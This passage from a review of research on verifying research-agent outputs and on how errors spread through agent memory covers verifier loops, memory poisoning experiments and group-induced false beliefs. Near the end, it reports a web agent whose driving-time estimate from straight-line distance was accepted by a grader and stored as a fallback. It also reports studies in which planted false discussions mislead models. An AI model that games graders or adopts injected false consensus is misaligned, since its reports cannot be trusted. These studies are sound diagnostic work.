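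Even a good diagnosis can't help if the agent fails to find the evidence. One task was to analyze how efficiently the exchange operator CME Group generates cash. The first draft used annual data from third-party websites, and the fix given in the diagnosis was to use quarterly filings. GPT-4.1 found the operating cash flow for the first quarter of 2024 but reported the 2025 figure as unavailable, so every calculation that depended on it failed. It also replaced a correct net income figure with a wrong one and dropped a 500-million-dollar debt from the list. The score fell from 14 to 10. On another task about detecting faked videos, a diagnosis raised GPT-4.1's score from 50 to 79. The new report added specific legal obligations and figures on how detectors perform outside the laboratory, but lost a statistic on harm to women.

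Sabharwal and colleagues attribute much of the damage to rewriting. LangChain's framework plans, searches and writes the whole report again in every round. Between the second and third versions of the report, GPT-4.1 kept only 27 per cent of the cited web addresses and lost 24 per cent of the criteria it had met. DeepSeek kept 54 per cent of the addresses and lost 9 per cent of the criteria. A comparison of three models can't establish the cause, but an agent that discards its draft has to find every fact again, and some of those searches will fail.

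The researchers also found that the second diagnosis helped weak reports more than strong ones. For GPT-4.1, the reports that improved had scored 45 on average beforehand, and those that got worse had scored 66. They conclude that a further round is most useful when much is still missing. Chance probably explains part of this pattern. If scores vary from one rewrite to the next, a report that scored unusually high will tend to score lower in the next version, whatever the feedback.

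### One round of DeepVerifier

*Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepVerifier, a checker that has to produce its diagnosis without the answer key. It examines an agent's answer to a question and the log of how the agent found it. Suppose an agent is asked in what year a rice scientist published her first paper, and it answers 1998 after reading a biography on a university website. One round of checking works as follows.

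1. A model summarises the log. For each step, it lists the sources that the agent visited and the information it took from them. The logs that Wan and colleagues collected averaged 8.2 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), far too long for a model to read at once.
2. The model compares the summary with a list of 13 common kinds of failure. Wan and colleagues compiled the list from 555 mistakes that two people had identified in failed runs on a different set of questions. Here the model might flag that the agent relied on a secondary source.
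3. It writes up to three yes-or-no questions, each paired with a source that could answer it. One might ask whether a publication database lists any paper by the scientist from before 1998.
4. A second agent searches the web and answers these questions.
5. A judge reads the original answer, the summary, the suspected errors and the new findings, and gives a score from 1 to 4. A score of 3 or 4 accepts the answer and ends the loop.
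6. If the score is 1 or 2, the judge writes a short reflection and at most three instructions, such as to search the database by the author's identifier. It may suggest an answer if the findings already contain one. The agent then tries again.

Wan and colleagues tested which parts of the procedure matter, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet both to run the agent that produced the answers and to check them. The published percentages imply that 42 of the answers were wrong and 48 right. The full procedure rejected 30 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. A judge that couldn't look anything up rejected 6 wrong answers and no right ones. An agent that could search but had no specific questions rejected 20 wrong answers and 3 right ones. It tended to solve the whole task again, which left it open to the same mistakes as the original agent. On the separation measure from the code-review experiments,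 the full procedure scored 51, the agent without specific questions 41 and the judge without searches 14. Searching therefore accounts for most of the improvement over the judge, and specific questions account for the rest.

On all 165 development questions in GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need web browsing, file handling and reasoning, the loop raised accuracy from about 52 per cent to 60.1 per cent in the fourth round, a gain of just under 8 points, or about 13 questions. After ten rounds, accuracy was about 59 per cent. With GPT-4.1, the best gain was 3 points, from 29.5 to 32.5 per cent.

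Accuracy doesn't always peak after the fourth round. On XBench-DeepSearch, a set of Chinese search questions, it rose from 41 to 47 per cent after two rounds, fell back to 41 after the third and ended at 44. On BrowseComp, whose answers are extremely hard to find, accuracy rose from 5 to 10 per cent and ended at 9. Fluctuations as large as those on XBench make it hard to tell how many rounds are best.

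Wan and colleagues explain the peak and subsequent decline by two opposing effects. The loop corrects many wrong answers in the early rounds, but these corrections soon become rare, while the verifier continues to reject some right answers, which the agent may then replace. Rejecting a right answer can be especially harmful here because the judge's feedback marks the answer as wrong and includes instructions for finding another one.

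### Choosing among answers without revising them

A system can also use a checker to choose between separate attempts, without asking the agent to revise them. In *FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent answered the same question up to four times. A model first splits the question into requirements. For a question about a film, these might be its decade, its theme and an award that a critic of the film had won. For each candidate answer, the model searches for evidence on every requirement and marks it as supported, not found or contradicted. The system selects the answer with the highest share of supported requirements, and the search stops early if one answer meets them all.

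Over four benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of GPT-5-mini from 59.2 per cent for a single attempt to 67.4, and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 71.3 to 76.9. Those gains of 8.2 and 5.6 points include the benefit of having several attempts to choose from. Asking the model to combine the same four answers into one gave 66.3 and 76.8 per cent, so checking each requirement added only 1.1 and 0.1 points over that simpler method. Majority voting did worse, at 60.1 and 73.1 per cent, because the right answer was often in the minority.

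The advantage grew with more attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 49.5 per cent with one attempt to 70.0 per cent with sixteen, while majority voting hardly improved.

Partial evidence can mislead a checker because an answer can fit most of a question and fail on one condition. In a small sample of wrong answers from Gemini, 81 per cent of the individual requirements still counted as supported, so a checker that looks for general plausibility may accept such answers. Treating "not found" as "supported" lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 60.5 to 50.5 per cent, almost back to the level of a single attempt.

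Zhao and colleagues reviewed 266 of these marks and agreed with 96 per cent. The marks also exposed faults in the benchmark. One question was based on a mix-up between an article's author and an architecture medal winner with the same name. The researchers confirmed ten such errors among 200 questions and corrected them before reporting their results on that set.

### Why short answers improved and reports often did not

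The four studies differ in several respects at once, so comparing their totals can't isolate one cause.

| Study | Output | Feedback or check | When the process stops | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Long report | General request, or requests for content or format | After a fixed number of rounds | Rubric coverage and source support, judged by GPT-4.1-mini |
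| Sabharwal and colleagues | Long report | General request, or a diagnosis based on the rubric | After a fixed number of rounds | Rubric coverage, including listed facts, judged by GPT-5.2 |
| Wan and colleagues | Short answer | Up to three specific questions, checked on the web | When the verifier accepts the answer, or after ten rounds | Agreement with a known answer |
| Zhao and colleagues | Short answer | A search for evidence on each requirement | When an answer meets every requirement, or after a fixed number of attempts | Agreement with a known answer, judged by GPT-5.4-mini |

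The scores for short answers come closest to measuring truth, if the answer key is right. When Zhao and colleagues reviewed 200 of GPT-5.4-mini's decisions, they disagreed with one. The rubric scores for reports measure truth only for the facts that the experts listed. If a revision adds a false sentence about something else, the rubric score may not change, and source checks catch only some of these sentences. A panel of experts wouldn't fully solve this, because the specialists in the DeepFact study missed many planted errors in reports from their own fields.

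A short answer is also easier to protect during revision, because each question has only one answer, which the system can accept and leave alone. A report may meet 25 criteria and fail 15, and rewriting all of it to fix the failures could spoil the parts that met the other 25. Short-answer questions of the kind Zhao and colleagues used also state the conditions the answer must meet, which gives the checker a list to verify. Someone who asks for a report on rice and warm nights usually doesn't list what a complete report would contain, and the agents in the two report studies never saw the rubric.

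The type of feedback mattered within studies as well as between them. The same models and framework gained far more from a diagnosis than from a general request, and Wan and colleagues' checker caught more wrong answers with specific questions than with a search tool alone. Access to evidence seems to help most when the critique identifies a doubtful claim and a source that could settle it.

The rule for stopping also affects the result. DeepVerifier leaves an accepted answer unchanged, so a right answer is at risk only if the verifier rejects it, but a wrong answer that the verifier accepts stays wrong. In the test with 42 wrong answers, the verifier accepted 12, which further rounds would not have corrected. Continuing without a good verdict is also risky. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, making a search agent continue a single run helped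 at first but eventually lowered accuracy, while using a modest amount of compute on a verifier contributed to gains of up to 20 points.

In both report studies, by contrast, each revision replaced the previous version even if it was worse. In Sabharwal and colleagues' study, 21 of GPT-4.1's 50 reports improved after the second diagnosis, by 8.2 points on average, and 27 got worse, by an average of 15.6 points. Keeping the better version of each report would have turned the overall average loss of 5.0 points into a gain of 3.4. That calculation uses the rubric to decide which version is better, so a working agent would need another way to tell. It could compare the two versions claim by claim and require a reason for every fact or citation that was removed.

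## Experiments on how a stored error affects later tasks

A false claim that survives revision can enter long-term memory when the agent saves its report. Researchers measure the effect on later tasks by changing what the memory contains, keeping the model and tasks the same, and comparing the results.

*StateWise* (2026) tests the effect of a single memory record in 150 cases. The agent received the correct record, the same record with an error, or no record, while its other records, instructions and starting files stayed the same. The error lowered task completion and led to more unsafe actions. Removing the record reduced the harm but didn't restore performance, because the agent then lacked information it needed. Correcting a false record, when possible, is therefore better than deleting it.

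*The Compliance Trap* (2026) also varies whether the agent sees a memory only at its first decision, at every decision, or only after its first few actions. This can distinguish an agent that never acts on a misleading memory from one that acts on it and then recovers. Misleading memories did harm when the agent acted on them and failed to recover.

### Agents imitate the records they retrieve

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents on long sequences of tasks. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path over the next three seconds, and one identified attacks in network traffic. For each task, the agent retrieved one to four records of similar earlier tasks to use as examples. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than current models.

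The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output is right, but it also spreads errors from stored outputs to new tasks.

To measure that spread, they compared the driving agent with a version that retrieved the same earlier tasks but saw the correct path for each one. The agent that used its own records did worse from the start. When it saved every run, or let a model decide which runs to save, the gap widened over time. When it saved only paths close to the correct one, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the correct paths. In another test, the researchers added noise to the starting records. Performance fell quickly within 500 tasks, even though the agent saved nothing new.

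| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that matched the answer key | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Even a poor filter helped the hospital agent. When it saved only runs in which the model signalled that it had finished the task, it saved about 1,780 runs but answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58 per cent of the saved runs were wrong. Its accuracy was still more than double that of the agent that saved every run. The filter may have excluded runs that broke down halfway, which would make especially bad examples.

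The last row of the table represents a perfect human reviewer, which the researchers simulated with the answer key. Research agents rarely get verdicts this reliable on their work.

The effect of deleting records also depended on the quality of the verdicts. Xiong and colleagues removed records the agent had used at least five times with poor average results. When they used the answer key to identify poor results, accuracy rose from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent for the hospital agent and from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent for the network agent. When a model judged the results instead, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, probably because the model misjudged useful records and the system deleted them. Deleting records the agent had hardly used recently was safer, shrinking the memory by 60 to 85 per cent and lowering accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

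A record can also be right when the agent stores it and become wrong later. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models with out-of-date experience carried over in the conversation, a memory file, retrieved notes or a reusable script. Success fell with all four, and fell further when the agent had completed more tasks the old way. The agents nearly always remembered the content they needed, such as the participants in a meeting, so their failures probably came from outdated procedures. They still needed memory, because they completed only 3 to 10 per cent of these tasks if they hadn't done the earlier one.

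### How a deleted rule can return

Most of these experiments concern records. Agents can also store rules, such as a household agent's rule that it should search every cabinet before heating food. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) argue in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that stored rules carry a further risk, error reproduction, in which the agent infers an old error again from new records.

1. The user asks for a heated egg. The agent retrieves the rule, opens all the cabinets, goes to the microwave that was in plain sight, and heats the egg.
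2. The system logs the run as a success, including the pointless search.
3. After several such runs, a model reads the records to find out what successful runs have in common. It infers that they begin with a search of the cabinets and stores this as a new rule.
4. An engineer deletes the original rule. The new one stays in memory, and even if the engineer deletes that too, the model can infer it again from the records.
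5. In a kitchen with more cabinets, the agent reaches its limit of 50 steps before it heats anything.

Wang and colleagues propose keeping the records and using rules only as temporary guidance. Before each task, the agent retrieves similar records. It either uses them directly or has a model derive one of three kinds of guidance from them: a pattern of actions from successful runs, a higher-level plan, or warnings from failures. The system chooses among these four options mainly by how well each has worked on similar tasks, and deletes the guidance after the task. An error can still pass from guidance to actions to records, but the agent no longer retrieves old inferences as if they were established.

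### Records, rules or temporary guidance

Wang and colleagues tested these designs on three benchmarks: ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks through text commands; WebShop, a simulated online store; and ScienceWorld, a text-based world of elementary science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. The researchers then froze its memory and tested it on new tasks. The table gives the average success rate over three repetitions, in per cent.

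| Model and tasks | No memory | Records | Rules | Both | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, science | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
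| Qwen3-Coder-Next, science | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, household | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, shopping | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, science | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

The paper's title is broader than its results. Agents that kept records, rules or both did better than the agent without memory in 26 of 27 comparisons. The exception was Llama-4-Scout with both on the science tasks, where the difference was about one task in 60. The evidence against keeping rules alongside records is stronger, because adding rules lowered success in seven of the nine settings and raised it only for Gemma-4-31B on shopping and science. On science, keeping both also led to a higher score than temporary guidance, but that lead is well within the variation between repetitions.

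Llama-4-Scout's success rate on science tasks fell from 20.0 per cent with records alone to 7.2 per cent with both records and rules, but false rules may not be the cause. With both kinds of memory, the agent averaged 1.15 model calls per task, compared with 5.25 with records alone, so many runs must have ended almost immediately. Early stopping doesn't fully explain the failures either, because the agent with rules alone made nearly as few calls and still succeeded on 18.9 per cent of tasks.

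Temporary guidance differs from the other designs both in what it stores and in how it adapts its use of records to the task. To isolate the effect of storage, Wang and colleagues compared agents that generated guidance in the same way and then either discarded it or kept it for later tasks. Discarding it was better in all four settings, by 28 percentage points on household tasks and 12 on shopping for Llama-4-Scout, and by 3 and 7 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. In a separate test, they gave the temporary-guidance agent a fixed set of stored rules that a stronger model had screened, and its success rate at shopping fell from 56 to 44 per cent.

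These comparisons support discarding stored rules in the tested settings, but they don't show that the harm came from agents repeating stored errors. The agents could use only a fixed amount of retrieved text, so the rules may have taken space from more useful records.

For more direct evidence, the researchers traced which earlier rules had been in the agent's context during the runs that produced each new rule. They flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, a new rule was more likely to be flagged if the context had included a flagged rule, by as much as 55 percentage points.

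This is only an association. Suppose heating tasks are hard and agents retrieve heating rules mainly on those tasks. Both old and new heating rules will then be flagged, even if they are all correct. The published results also omit the number of rules in each group, and Wang and colleagues did not recheck the totals against the underlying logs. They acknowledge that the audit can't establish that one faulty rule caused another.

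*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) offers some causal evidence that a stored error can persist partly by influencing later exchanges. It planted errors in the memory of conversational models and measured separately how much each error persisted by staying in memory and how much by changing the questions that followed. In OLMo3-7B, errors about plans lasted longest, and both effects sustained them. In Qwen2.5-7B, errors about preferences lasted longest, mainly by staying in memory. The experiment didn't test whether a model infers the same error again as a new rule.

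### Agents that ignore their stored lessons

A rule can reproduce an error only if it affects what the agent does. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the content of rules often has little effect. They tested four memory systems with a range of models on questions, mathematics, household tasks and websites. In some runs they emptied the retrieved records, shuffled their steps or replaced them with records from unrelated tasks. In others they damaged the condensed lessons, for example by garbling the actions a lesson mentioned or replacing its whole text with meaningless symbols.

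On most tasks, damaging the records lowered performance substantially, while damaging the lessons changed little. One system stored only lessons, so records couldn't have drawn attention away from them. Removing this system's lessons lowered its success on websites, but replacing them with symbols barely changed its success and sometimes raised it slightly. The agent seemed to benefit from having some text there, whatever the text meant. Larger Qwen models were no more sensitive to the content of lessons than smaller ones, across sizes from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

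This is compatible with the finding that stored rules do harm. An agent can easily disregard nonsense or advice about an unrelated task, but a false rule it inferred from its own runs is harder to disregard because it is fluent and relevant.

An average success rate can also hide effects that cancel out. If lessons help on ten tasks and hurt on ten others, garbling all of them leaves the rate unchanged. Zhao and colleagues found tasks that an agent completed without lessons and failed with them. For the two Qwen models they examined, most of these failures occurred because a lesson distracted the agent from the user's request. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, half of the failures on map tasks occurred because the agent jumped to a conclusion after a lesson suggested that something ought to be there. In the rice study, a rule that warm nights reduce yields everywhere could similarly lead an agent to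 skip the check.

Rules might also do harm without the agent following them, by distracting it or taking up space. A small test by Wang and colleagues is compatible with this. Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. It completed about 7 tasks without any rules, 12 with correct rules and 6 with incorrect ones. The loss of about one task with incorrect rules is smaller than the loss that storing rules caused for Llama-4-Scout, so false content may not be the main reason for Llama-4-Scout's loss. Repeating the comparison of stored and discarded guidance with meaningless text of the same length would help to separate the explanations.

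### Copying an example after finding the right answer

Worked examples, which are closer to records than to lessons, can override a model's own reasoning. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, gave small models a memory of solved problems that all shared a misleading pattern. In one case, the stored problems always doubled a total when they mentioned Tuesday. A new problem kept that wording but asked for the total without the doubling. The model wrote that the correct answer was 61 but still answered 122. In another case, it correctly worked out a travel time of 8 minutes but answered 17, the number of minutes left, which the stored problems had asked for.

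The model could solve these problems, so asking it to recalculate might not help while the misleading examples remain in its context. Retrieving more examples made the errors more common. The model answered one question correctly with up to eight stored examples and wrongly with twelve or more, and the same trend appeared across the mathematics problems. If several records share an error, their agreement can influence the model as if it were independent evidence.

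The model didn't always follow the stored examples. In programming tasks, these examples used functions that worked in the required version of a library, but the model sometimes reverted to a function from its training data that no longer existed in that version. Its confidence was about 96 per cent whether it followed the examples or ignored them, so confidence would not have revealed the error.

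Tran and colleagues propose detecting false memories from a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes before it answers. Their method changes the question and measures whether those numbers shift as they should. Given a false-memory case and a sound one, it ranked the false one as more suspect 72 to 86 per cent of the time on the more realistic benchmarks, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The method requires access to the model's internals and a set of specially written questions. They tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for frontier models.

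### False memories that come from a group

When several agents share a memory, an error can also become established because the agents repeat it to one another. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the Mandela effect, in which many people have the same false memory.

Thirteen models first answered 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model then read a discussion in which other agents gave plausible but false evidence for a wrong answer, and answered again. In a separate condition, the system condensed the discussion into a short summary of its conclusions, and the model answered alone with the summary as background. A research agent that reads a shared summary of findings is in a similar position. The table gives the percentage of initially right answers that became wrong.

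| Model | After reading the discussion | With only the stored summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.3% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 47.7% |

The summary did less damage than the discussion for 12 of the 13 models, perhaps because it left out much of the persuasive detail, but the damage was still large for most of them. Llama 3.1 8B did much worse with the summary than with the discussion, and the study doesn't establish why.

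Xu and colleagues also tested groups whose members had assigned roles, such as an expert who endorsed the false answer and a doubter who eventually accepted it. When models answered straight after the discussion, these groups misled most of them more than groups without roles did. The results for groups with roles are unreliable when summaries were stored, because the published figures contradict each other. For GPT-5, the share of right answers that became wrong implies a total error rate of at most 19 per cent, but the paper reports 39 per cent.

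Instructing GPT-4o to work out its own view first, and to justify any departure from it, reduced the share of right answers it lost after an ordinary discussion from 46 to 18 per cent. Training produced a similar benefit but could also make a model reject correct advice. A Llama model trained only to resist false discussions abandoned 38.5 per cent of its right answers even when the other agents supported them. Adding examples of helpful advice to the training reduced this to 1.1 per cent, while the share lost to misleading groups whose agents had roles rose only from 18.2 to 21.5 per cent.

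The discussions in this study were designed to mislead, so the rates don't predict how often research agents will mislead one another by accident. Multiple-choice questions also give the model a wrong answer to adopt, whereas the false claim in the rice study would have to compete with any other answer the model could write.

### How far these tasks resemble research

Household and shopping tasks are far more repetitive than research. ALFWorld has six kinds of task, and the new ScienceWorld tasks in Wang and colleagues' experiments were variations on the 30 types the agents had practised. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives examples of rules that agents store for simple science tasks like these. One is to test conductivity by building a circuit, observing the switch and putting the substance in the matching box. An agent can reuse a fixed procedure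 like this almost unchanged. A research agent rarely repeats a study so exactly, so it may find fewer close matches to imitate. However, it is likely to store findings as well as procedures, and a finding about rice can affect questions that have little else in common with the original study.

The benchmarks also report correctly whether the agent succeeded. Temporary guidance depends on this, because the system learns from successes and failures what kind of guidance to generate. In the rice study, the script ran and the agent finished its report, so the system would log the run as a success despite the error. Guidance based on that record could repeat the error even if the agent never stored a rule.

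Quiz questions probably understate the effect of memory on research, because models already know many of the answers from training, but training can't supply the result of an analysis that a model ran last week. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on two collections of questions that require combining several facts, using 100 questions from each. With intact memory, it answered 62 correctly on the first collection and 48 on the second. With damaged records or lessons, it answered 62 to 65 correctly on the first and 43 to 47 on the second.

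Experiments on more realistic work suggest that memory does matter. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) paused agents at the point where their context window was replaced, then changed only their saved notes. In deep-research tasks, replacing those notes with notes from another task lowered success by 16.7 percentage points, the largest drop from this swap in any of the four environments. But the swapped notes were irrelevant rather than subtly false, and the agents used them within one long task.

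*MemDev-Bench* (2026) used the histories of real software projects. The researchers selected 76 tasks that agents had solved in all three attempts without memory, then read the runs in which agents using one of five memory systems failed those tasks. In 115 of these runs, a memory had visibly shaped the decision that led to the failure. Agents applied old solutions whose assumptions no longer held, used them in the wrong part of the program, or changed more than the task required. Less often, they kept to a remembered solution after evidence contradicted it. Because the researchers chose only tasks that agents could already solve without memory, these failures don't show whether memory did more harm than good overall.

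The test most similar to the rice study comes from *Magnolia* (2026), a research agent for computational chemistry. Its developers repeated four tasks from one of its projects with memory on and off, using two models. Errors in the memory store carried over into the agent's answers, and correcting the store corrected the agent's later behaviour without changing the model. Four tasks with a handful of runs are too few to estimate how often this happens. The developers also took the answer key from the store, which gave the agent with memory an advantage.

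## Experiments on checking what enters memory

Developers can correct a memory store, as Magnolia's did, only after someone notices the error. A system can also check each entry before storing it. In this admission step, a model proposes an entry, a checker compares it with evidence, and the system stores or rejects it. Later tasks start from a false premise if the checker admits a false entry, and may lack information they need if it rejects a true one.

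Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, measured both errors on 400 unedited entries that models had written from two collections of long conversations. An entry counted as supported only if the conversation up to that point established its full meaning. Models assigned the labels, and human reviewers agreed with 96 per cent of those they sampled. Of the 391 entries with a clear label, 313 were supported and 78 were not.

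Three models then checked the entries. They saw either the passages the writer had cited, or those passages plus up to 12 more from a search of the earlier conversation. In a third version, they also received a list of every claim in the entry, including the links between facts. "Separation" is the measure from the code-review experiments.

| Checker | Material | Unsupported entries admitted | Supported entries admitted | Separation |
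|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Cited passages | 84.6% | 90.4% | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B | More passages | 80.8% | 90.1% | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B | More passages and list | 76.9% | 90.7% | 14 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Cited passages | 66.7% | 83.7% | 17 |
| Gemma-4-31B | More passages | 76.9% | 97.1% | 20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | More passages and list | 59.0% | 93.9% | 35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Cited passages | 83.3% | 94.6% | 11 |
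| Llama-3.3-70B | More passages | 89.7% | 97.4% | 8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | More passages and list | 88.5% | 97.4% | 9 |

If the agent stored everything, 20 per cent of the entries in its memory would be unsupported. The best checker in the table would lower that to about 14 per cent but would also discard 19 supported entries.

The extra passages mainly helped true entries with poor citations get into memory. The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5 per cent of entries in one collection and 51 per cent in the other, but the wider conversation supported about 60 per cent of these. Gemma admitted 58 per cent of these supported entries when it was given only the cited passages and 96 per cent when it was also given the extra ones. However, the extra passages also led Gemma and Llama to admit more unsupported entries.

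### True parts and an unsupported whole

An entry can be unsupported even when each fact in it is true. Suppose a log records that yields fell in 2022 and much later records that nights in 2022 were warm. An entry stating that yields fell because of the warm nights adds a cause the log doesn't establish.

To study such cases, Liu and Zhao built 70 sets of examples in which the relevant passages were either close together or scattered through a conversation. With scattered passages, Qwen caught 8.6 per cent of the invalid entries when it judged each entry as a whole, and 11.4 per cent when it had the list of assertions. When the researchers replaced the related passages with irrelevant ones of the same length, Qwen's acceptance of the same invalid entries fell from 88 to 10 per cent without the list, and from 88 to 0 with it. The errors therefore came from several true, relevant passages making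 the unsupported combination look supported, not from the length of the text. Liu and Zhao call this the distributed-evidence paradox, because many valid entries also depend on combining scattered passages.

Splitting entries into separate facts, a common method of fact-checking, made models worse at detecting unsupported links between facts. In a test of 512 entries, Qwen detected 61 per cent of unsupported links when it checked whole entries and 17 per cent when it checked the facts one by one. Gemma's rate fell from 94 per cent to zero and Llama's from 60 per cent to zero. This is partly because two entries that differ only in how they connect the same facts become identical when split, so no checker can tell them apart.

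### How a finding loses its qualifications

Summarising can also remove the words that limit a claim. The rice study might produce this sequence:

| Stage | Text | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis log | In region A, yields were 8 per cent lower in years with warm nights. Those years were also dry. Regions B to E are still to be analysed. | |
| First entry | Warm nights went with 8 per cent lower yields in region A. Analysis of regions B to E is planned. | The drought, a rival explanation, is missing |
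| After one merge | Warm nights lowered yields by 8 per cent in region A. The study covers regions A to E. | An association has become a cause, and a plan has become part of the study |
| After another merge | A five-region study found that warm nights lower rice yields by 8 per cent. | The result now applies to regions that nobody has analysed |

A checker that looks up "8 per cent", "warm nights" and the five regions will find all of them in the log.

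Liu and Zhao found similar changes in real entries. One woman hoped to found a sports academy, but the memory recorded that she was actively building it. A man had been playing the piano again for four months and was also learning the violin, but the memory recorded that he had been learning the violin for four months. The cited passages seemed to support that entry, and the error became apparent only when the check covered more of the conversation.

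Such changes became more common as models rewrote the entries. Between the first extraction and the fourth round of rewriting, the share of entries that misstated whether something was planned, uncertain or done rose from 16 to 78 per cent for Gemma and from 12 to 93 per cent for Qwen. Errors about when something happened rose from under 10 per cent to 70 per cent for Gemma and 91 per cent for Qwen. The rounds didn't contain the same entries, so these figures don't measure how quickly a single entry becomes inaccurate.

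### Closer checks that reject true entries

Asking the checker to verify more details can make it reject valid entries more often. Liu and Zhao took supported entries and added statements to the list that the checker had to verify. The added statements came from other entries about the same conversation and had been judged true in earlier checks. With four extra statements, the admission rate for these valid entries fell from 93.3 to 2.6 per cent for Gemma and from 97.4 to 35.5 per cent for Llama, but only from 99.4 to 98.1 per cent for Qwen. Qwen's confidence fell for nearly every entry, but most entries stayed above its threshold for admission.

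Gemma's pass rate fell too far to be explained by small doubts adding up. If each of the four statements had passed independently and as often as the entry itself, about 71 per cent of entries would still have passed. The design suggests another explanation, because the extra statements came from other entries but the checker was given the same passages as before. If those passages didn't cover the extra statements, a checker that required support for every statement was right to refuse. The result is a good reason to test a longer checklist before using it, but weaker evidence that careful checking itself is harmful.

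Rejecting a correct entry can do as much harm as admitting a false one. Liu and Zhao tested how both errors affect later answers. Replacing a correct entry with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points on questions that the distortion affected. Removing the entry raised it by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that only this entry could answer. These figures are close to the worst case because Liu and Zhao chose questions that depended on the entry.

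### Lessons from chance outcomes

A memory entry can also match the log but contain the wrong lesson. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether agents turn chance outcomes into rules. Each of 256 invented tasks, such as making a backup, offered two tools. A log of at least 180 runs per tool showed that one succeeded 80 to 93 per cent of the time and the other 50 to 70 per cent. A scripted run then used one of the tools and either succeeded or failed. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using the instructions of ReasoningBank, a memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the result of the scripted run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

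Chance successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool had succeeded, the 11 models chose it again 0.4 per cent of the time with the lesson and 0.3 per cent with an irrelevant note. Chance failures had a much larger effect: after the better tool had failed, the models switched to the worse one 11.6 per cent of the time with the lesson and 0.4 per cent with the irrelevant note. The models differed widely: Qwen 3.8 Max switched in 39 per cent of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 28 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

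Some switches occurred because the agent applied a lesson without its original condition. In one task, Qwen's lesson was to try the other backup tool in the same run if the first one failed. In the next session, it applied the lesson to a new run and started with the worse tool. Some switches may not have been mistakes, since a recent failure can mean that a tool has broken. The effect was 4 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, and 18 when it didn't.

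Two changes to the instructions lowered the switching rate. Asking the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand reduced it from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent. Using one instruction for both outcomes, with the option to recommend no change, reduced it to 3.1 per cent. But every failure in the experiment was random, so the new instructions might also stop an agent from learning that a tool really has broken.

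The reassuring result for chance successes depends on the log, which contained hundreds of reasons to avoid the worse tool. A research agent rarely has such a record for a new method. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-browsing agent without one. When a map website failed to load, the agent estimated a driving time from the straight-line distance. The grader accepted the answer, and the agent stored the method as a reliable fallback. The earlier this method entered memory in a run, the more often the agent retrieved it later.

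A faulty verdict can also create a false lesson. The agent was asked how much a customer had spent on a certain day and correctly answered "$0.00". The grading program marked this wrong because it required "0". The agent then stored unnecessary advice to look for purchases under other accounts. The verdict came from the benchmark's own answer key, so even verdicts from outside the agent need checking.

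Ye and colleagues also gave the lesson-writing model the grading criteria, error messages from the website and clearer instructions. With the tasks in one shuffled order, these additions raised the agent's success rate from 49.8 to 52.7 per cent, but the agent without memory still did better, at 54.8 per cent.

### Agents that grade their own memories

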